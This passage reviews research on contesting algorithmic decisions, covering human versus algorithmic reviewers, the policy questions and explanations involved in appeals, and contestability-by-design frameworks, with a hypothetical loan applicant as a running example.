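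A later experiment, reported in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), found a clearer benefit from human involvement. The setting was a city government's search for illegal holiday rentals, based on a system that Amsterdam had proposed. The researchers first interviewed 21 people who rented out their properties to holidaymakers. They then gave 223 participants a scenario in which either an algorithm alone or an algorithm and a human identified the illegal rentals. They also varied whether the algorithm followed fixed rules or estimated probabilities, and whether its data were public.

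Participants rated the combination of human and algorithm as more able and more benevolent than the algorithm alone. An exploratory analysis suggested that they also thought it had more integrity. The type of algorithm and the source of its data had no clear effect of their own. The researchers' analysis suggests that human involvement made the process seem fairer because it made the decision maker seem more capable and more honest. If so, adding a person nobody considers competent or independent would do little to make the process seem fairer.

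The human's role may explain some of the conflicting results. Yurrita and colleagues point out that the human supervised the algorithm in the 2023 loan experiment and in an earlier one by Wang and colleagues, neither of which found a benefit. In a study by Nagtegaal, the algorithm advised a human who made the decision, and this could improve perceptions of procedural justice. For complex tasks, however, participants favoured this combination over a human alone only when they saw both options. Conjoint experiments always show options side by side, so they may bring out preferences that people would not express about a single process.

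Most of these experiments concern the original decision, while the submitters were writing about appeals. Their results are still relevant to appeals if people distrust algorithms generally. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) found that people judged identical assessments less fair when they believed a model rather than a human analyst had produced them. People could distrust an algorithmic reviewer in the same way, even if its decisions were as good as a human's. The people Yurrita and colleagues interviewed for their separate study of contestability also preferred human reviewers.

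### The preferred reviewer may not be the most accurate

These experiments recorded what people chose, or how they rated a process described to them. None measured whether human reviewers correct more errors than algorithmic reviewers do. The results are useful to an organisation that wants people to use its appeals process and accept the outcome, but they do not show whether National Australia Bank is right to object that human reviewers introduce errors of their own.

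If people prefer human reviewers partly because they hope to influence them, they could prefer a less accurate reviewer. Suppose 100 people appeal against a refusal, and 20 of the refusals were wrong. A lenient reviewer reverses 15 wrong refusals and 25 correct ones. A stricter reviewer reverses 18 wrong refusals and two correct ones. Many appellants would choose the lenient reviewer because 40% of appeals to her succeed, compared with 20% for the stricter one, but she leaves 30 cases wrongly decided and the stricter reviewer leaves four.

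Researchers could test this by giving human and algorithmic reviewers the same cases with known correct outcomes, and counting the errors they fix and the errors they introduce. This is feasible for a welfare debt, where payslips can show what someone earned each fortnight. It is much harder for a loan refusal, because a lender that turns an applicant away never finds out whether she would have repaid.

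## What can be contested, and what a person needs to do it

Lyons and colleagues combined submitters' views into an outline of how people could contest algorithmic decisions. Someone first has to settle four policy questions: what people can contest, who may contest it, who is accountable, and what type of review is available. A person contesting a decision then goes through a series of steps, from learning about the decision to receiving a new one.

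If the government gives no guidance, the decision maker answers the policy questions itself. For example, a bank could decide that customers may dispute the data it holds on them but not the model it uses. Lyons and colleagues quote Kaminski, who asks whether a company can provide a fair process when its interests differ from its users'.

### Grounds, standing and accountability

Submitters supported letting people contest algorithmic decisions that have a significant impact on a person, but many wanted "significant" defined. The Consumer Policy Research Centre asked whether the consumer, the service or someone else would decide what counts as significant. For example, a bank might consider it trivial to refuse a $500 credit increase that a customer needs to pay her rent.

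Principle 7 covered challenges to the "use or output of the algorithm". Microsoft thought the word "algorithm" was too narrow and preferred "AI system". The difference matters if, for example, a credit score is sound but the software shows staff a red warning for anyone who scores slightly below average. On a narrow reading of Principle 7, a customer could not object to the warning.

Other submitters wanted people to be able to contest the role of human decision makers, the algorithm's design and training data, and effects on whole groups, such as discrimination. Several warned that individuals would struggle to argue such grounds against a complex, opaque system. *From Stem to Stern*, a proposal for a 2024 workshop that Lyons co-organised, extends the grounds to everything involved in producing an AI system, including working conditions and environmental damage. No single appeals process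 could handle all these grounds. For example, a tribunal that might order a lender to reconsider a loan would be the wrong place to dispute a data centre's energy use.

Broader grounds also affect who should be able to contest. Submitters proposed class actions because AI systems often affect people as members of a group, and because individual court cases cost more. They also wanted lawyers, government and other groups to be able to act on a person's behalf. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner would also let people contest an algorithm that might affect them in future. They have no decision to appeal yet, so they would have to challenge the system itself.

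Kimberlee Weatherall and three co-authors wrote that accountability should fall on those "with the power to do something about the problem". Several organisations may share that power. If a lender buys its model from one company and its credit records from another, the first can retrain the model and the second can correct the records, but only the lender can grant the loan. *From Stem to Stern* calls this the "many hands problem". One person whom Yurrita and colleagues interviewed about a city's algorithm said the city should take responsibility towards the citizen, even if a contractor built the system.

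### From a refusal to a new decision

Suppose Maya applies for a $20,000 loan to buy a car. The lender's model estimates a 64% chance that she will repay it. The lender requires 70%, so it rejects her application. Its records wrongly include a $6,000 credit card debt that she has already paid off.

Maya first needs to know that the lender has made a decision and that she can contest it. The outline does not specify whether the lender must also tell her that it used a model. She then needs enough of an explanation to judge whether contesting the decision is worthwhile. An explanation such as "insufficient creditworthiness" would not lead her to the mistaken debt.

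Next, Maya needs a way to request a review. Submitters wanted the process to be clear, but none described it in detail. It could be anything from an online form to a letter. The lender also needs a deadline for answering, because Maya could lose the car while she waits, even if she eventually wins.

The result also depends on what the reviewer examines. A reviewer may find the error by checking the data with Maya, but not by only checking that the model ran properly. She gets the loan if correcting the record raises the estimate to 73%, but if it rises only to 68%, the lender refuses again and she needs a new explanation. In the outline, this cycle continues until she has no avenues of appeal left, but submitters did not agree on how many there should be.

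Principle 7 required this process to be efficient. Submitters agreed that delays could cause further harm, and a research group at the University of New South Wales worried that a flurry of objections might block decision-making. Many submitters also wanted the process to be clear, affordable and easy to use. Wendy Rogers of Macquarie University argued that the process needed resources to give everyone an equal opportunity to benefit. These aims can conflict. For example, an adviser who helps Maya prepare her case makes the process more accessible, but also slower and more expensive.

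The process must also fit the law and the original decision. The AI Now Institute wanted it to follow due process. Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller argued that government should meet a higher standard, partly because people cannot opt out of dealing with it. Unlike Maya, who can try another lender, a benefit claimant has no other welfare agency to try.

### What an explanation should contain

Submitters thought people need an explanation to contest a decision, but wrote little about what it should include. Some wanted it to describe the decision-making process. Microsoft suggested giving different people different explanations, since one person may need to know why a model produced its output and another may need to know how the organisation used it.

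Lyons and colleagues warn against relying on the technical explanations that researchers can currently extract from opaque models. Such explanations narrow the grounds for a challenge, because a person can hardly dispute something she hasn't been told about. A decision maker could also shape an explanation to discourage her from contesting the decision. They also distinguish explaining an outcome from justifying it. Maya might learn that her recorded debt lowered her score without learning why the lender thinks that debt should count so heavily.

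In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation, who made a similar distinction between explanations of how a system works and explanations of the norms and reasons behind its decisions. The experts also discussed a French welfare agency's model for predicting fraud. One expert thought that a claimant flagged by the model "doesn't stand a chance", because its designers had chosen indicators that were biased against people like her. An accurate description of those indicators would not solve her problem. For such cases, experts saw more promise in collective challenges to patterns of decisions.

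Two papers from 2026 examine counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have altered the result, such as earning $5,000 more. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, do not cite Lyons and colleagues but share their concern that a decision maker could choose explanations that serve its own interests. They imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong figure for her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank told her what ratio she needed, she could work out that she already met the requirement. But it could also truthfully tell her that a larger deposit would have been enough, and she would not discover the error. It would be simpler for the bank to check its records with her.

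Counterfactuals that change one characteristic at a time can miss discrimination. Huang and Grote point out that a model might reject someone it would have accepted as a white man, even though changing only the person's race or only their sex would make no difference. Testing every combination of three such characteristics, with one alternative for each, takes seven counterfactuals, and testing ten characteristics takes 1,023. Huang and Grote propose letting people put their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker. They would limit the number of questions because repeated questions could reveal private data or allow someone to reconstruct the model.

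Freiesleben and colleagues, who cite Lyons and colleagues, ask what evidence would be enough to reverse a decision. They prove that three common types of explanation, including counterfactuals, can show only that a model makes errors somewhere near a person's case. Suppose Maya learns from an explanation that she would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan. This suggests the model is wrong about some applicants like her, but its estimate for Maya could still be right.

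They identify three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal. The first is incorrect data, such as Maya's old debt. The second is relevant information that the model did not consider, perhaps a signed contract for a better-paid job. The third is disagreement between equally good models. If seven out of ten models refuse Maya and three approve her, at least three must be wrong about her, whichever answer is correct. A model picked at random from the ten therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. The outcome depended on which model the lender happened to choose, but this does not mean that her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, since the seven could all be right.

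Huang and Grote ask whether information is enough to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether it is enough to overturn the decision. The odd result about the larger loan could justify a review but not granting the loan. Lyons and colleagues left open whether the explanation that helps someone decide to contest is also sufficient for the review. The difference between the two standards suggests that it often will not be.

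Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the lender wants to apply its own standards correctly, and they set aside challenges to the standards themselves. Their proposals would be less useful to submitters who wanted to contest a system because its rules or training data were discriminatory.

### Building contestability into the system

Almada's contestability by design lets people object before a system makes any decisions, for example to the choice of data or the way the model represents them, whereas most submitters had in mind appeals after a decision. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) developed Almada's approach into a framework by reviewing research from 2016 to 2021.

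The framework has five features that a system should include:

- safeguards against harmful behaviour, such as a second system that checks decisions;
- controls that let staff, and sometimes decision subjects, correct or override a decision;
- explanations of the system's behaviour;
- a way to request human review;
- tools that let outsiders examine the system as a whole.

It also recommends six practices for the organisations involved: assessing possible harms before building the system, debating design choices with the people affected, checking quality during development, checking it again after deployment, training users to understand the system's limits, and allowing independent oversight.

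Maya's lender could apply some of this by showing her its data before deciding, so that she could point out the mistaken debt. It could also look for patterns in successful appeals, because an ordinary appeal might get Maya her loan without fixing the underlying fault. If many successful appeals involved debts that customers had already paid off, the lender could fix the source of the error for everyone.

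Alfrink and colleagues still include human review, so their framework adds to appeals instead of replacing them. They want organisations to answer Lyons and colleagues' four policy questions at the start of development. Because they also draw on Lyons and colleagues for several features, the overlap between the two frameworks is not independent evidence for either. Alfrink and colleagues describe their framework as preliminary and say it needs testing. They also warn that one-off consultations can turn into "participation theater".

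### What potential decision subjects wanted

Yurrita and colleagues asked 21 people what they would need to contest a decision made with a system that Amsterdam proposed in 2019 for finding illegal holiday rentals. When someone reports a property, a model estimates how likely it is to be an illegal rental, and officials use the estimate to decide whether to investigate. The case was hypothetical for the participants, because they came from six countries and the city had not deployed the system by January 2024.

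Each participant read a fictional letter from the city where they rented out their home. The letter said that they had broken the rental rules, warned of a penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone. They then read an information sheet about the system, which listed the features that had raised their risk score, such as the street code and whether the report was anonymous.

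Every participant first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, which the list of features did not explain. "Tell me the things I have actually missed", one said. What else they wanted depended on how much they knew about AI. Seven participants had low AI literacy, seven had medium and seven had high. The table shows the general pattern, with each row adding to the one above.

| Participants | Information they could use | What they might contest |
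|---|---|---|
| Low AI literacy | The reason for the decision | Whether the decision was correct, the rule and proof behind it, and whether using AI was legal |
| Medium AI literacy, or high without experience in AI fairness | The data | Bias, discrimination and privacy |
| High AI literacy with experience in AI fairness | The model, its development and the explanation of its output | The choice and weight of features, the model's robustness and faults in its development |

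Only two participants worked on AI from a fairness perspective, so the last row probably reflects very few people. Most participants wanted to resolve their own case before challenging the system. Some began to question the system itself when they imagined that the city had accused them even though they had never rented out the property, because the accusation would be hard to disprove.

The people and organisations in the study thought individuals could challenge a system more effectively as a group. With guidance from AI experts, the group could compare cases, find repeated errors and attract media attention. Many also wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge to help individuals and ask questions on their behalf.

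Participants valued the right to contest but thought it unfair to have to correct the system's mistakes. A few wanted compensation for the time it would take. One wanted city staff to challenge the AI's result before they sent a letter, and another suggested that the city discuss the case with the person before issuing a warning.

These interviews support the submitters' views that people need explanations and help, and that those harmed should not bear sole responsibility for finding errors. Participants were more specific about what a useful explanation contains: the rule someone has supposedly broken, the evidence that they broke it, and technical information for those who want it. Their idea of collective action was broader than the class actions in the submissions and included public campaigns and mutual support.

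The interviews give less support to KPMG's proposal for a government programme to improve public understanding of AI. Participants with low AI literacy were mostly uninterested in how the system worked because they did not know how they would use the information, so an adviser might help them more than a course on AI would.

All 21 participants had at least a bachelor's degree and were used to digital platforms. Some admitted they would not have read the information sheet outside the interview. People facing a real decision might therefore raise fewer objections to the system, and those with less education might need more help.

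Yurrita and colleagues criticise the framework by Lyons and colleagues but reuse its four policy questions, and they urge policymakers to answer them before people start contesting decisions. Their interviews suggest how people would like these questions answered, but interviews cannot determine who should have legal standing or how much a city should spend on reviews.

### What this means for designers

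Lyons and colleagues conclude that no single process will suit every decision. They say decision makers should design their own, within the law and considering the views of the people affected. HCI practitioners can help by designing new ways to contest decisions and doing research that informs policy. The team's article in Pursuit gives practical examples, such as letting people see the information a system has used, correct it and lodge a dispute.

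This work costs money, and Yurrita and colleagues note that public agencies often lack the staff for it. An agency that automates its initial decisions may have to spend some of the savings on reviews. They write that if the agency still cannot offer people a meaningful way to contest decisions, it may need to stop using the system. Freiesleben and colleagues likewise question whether an organisation should automate decisions if it cannot give people enough support to contest them.
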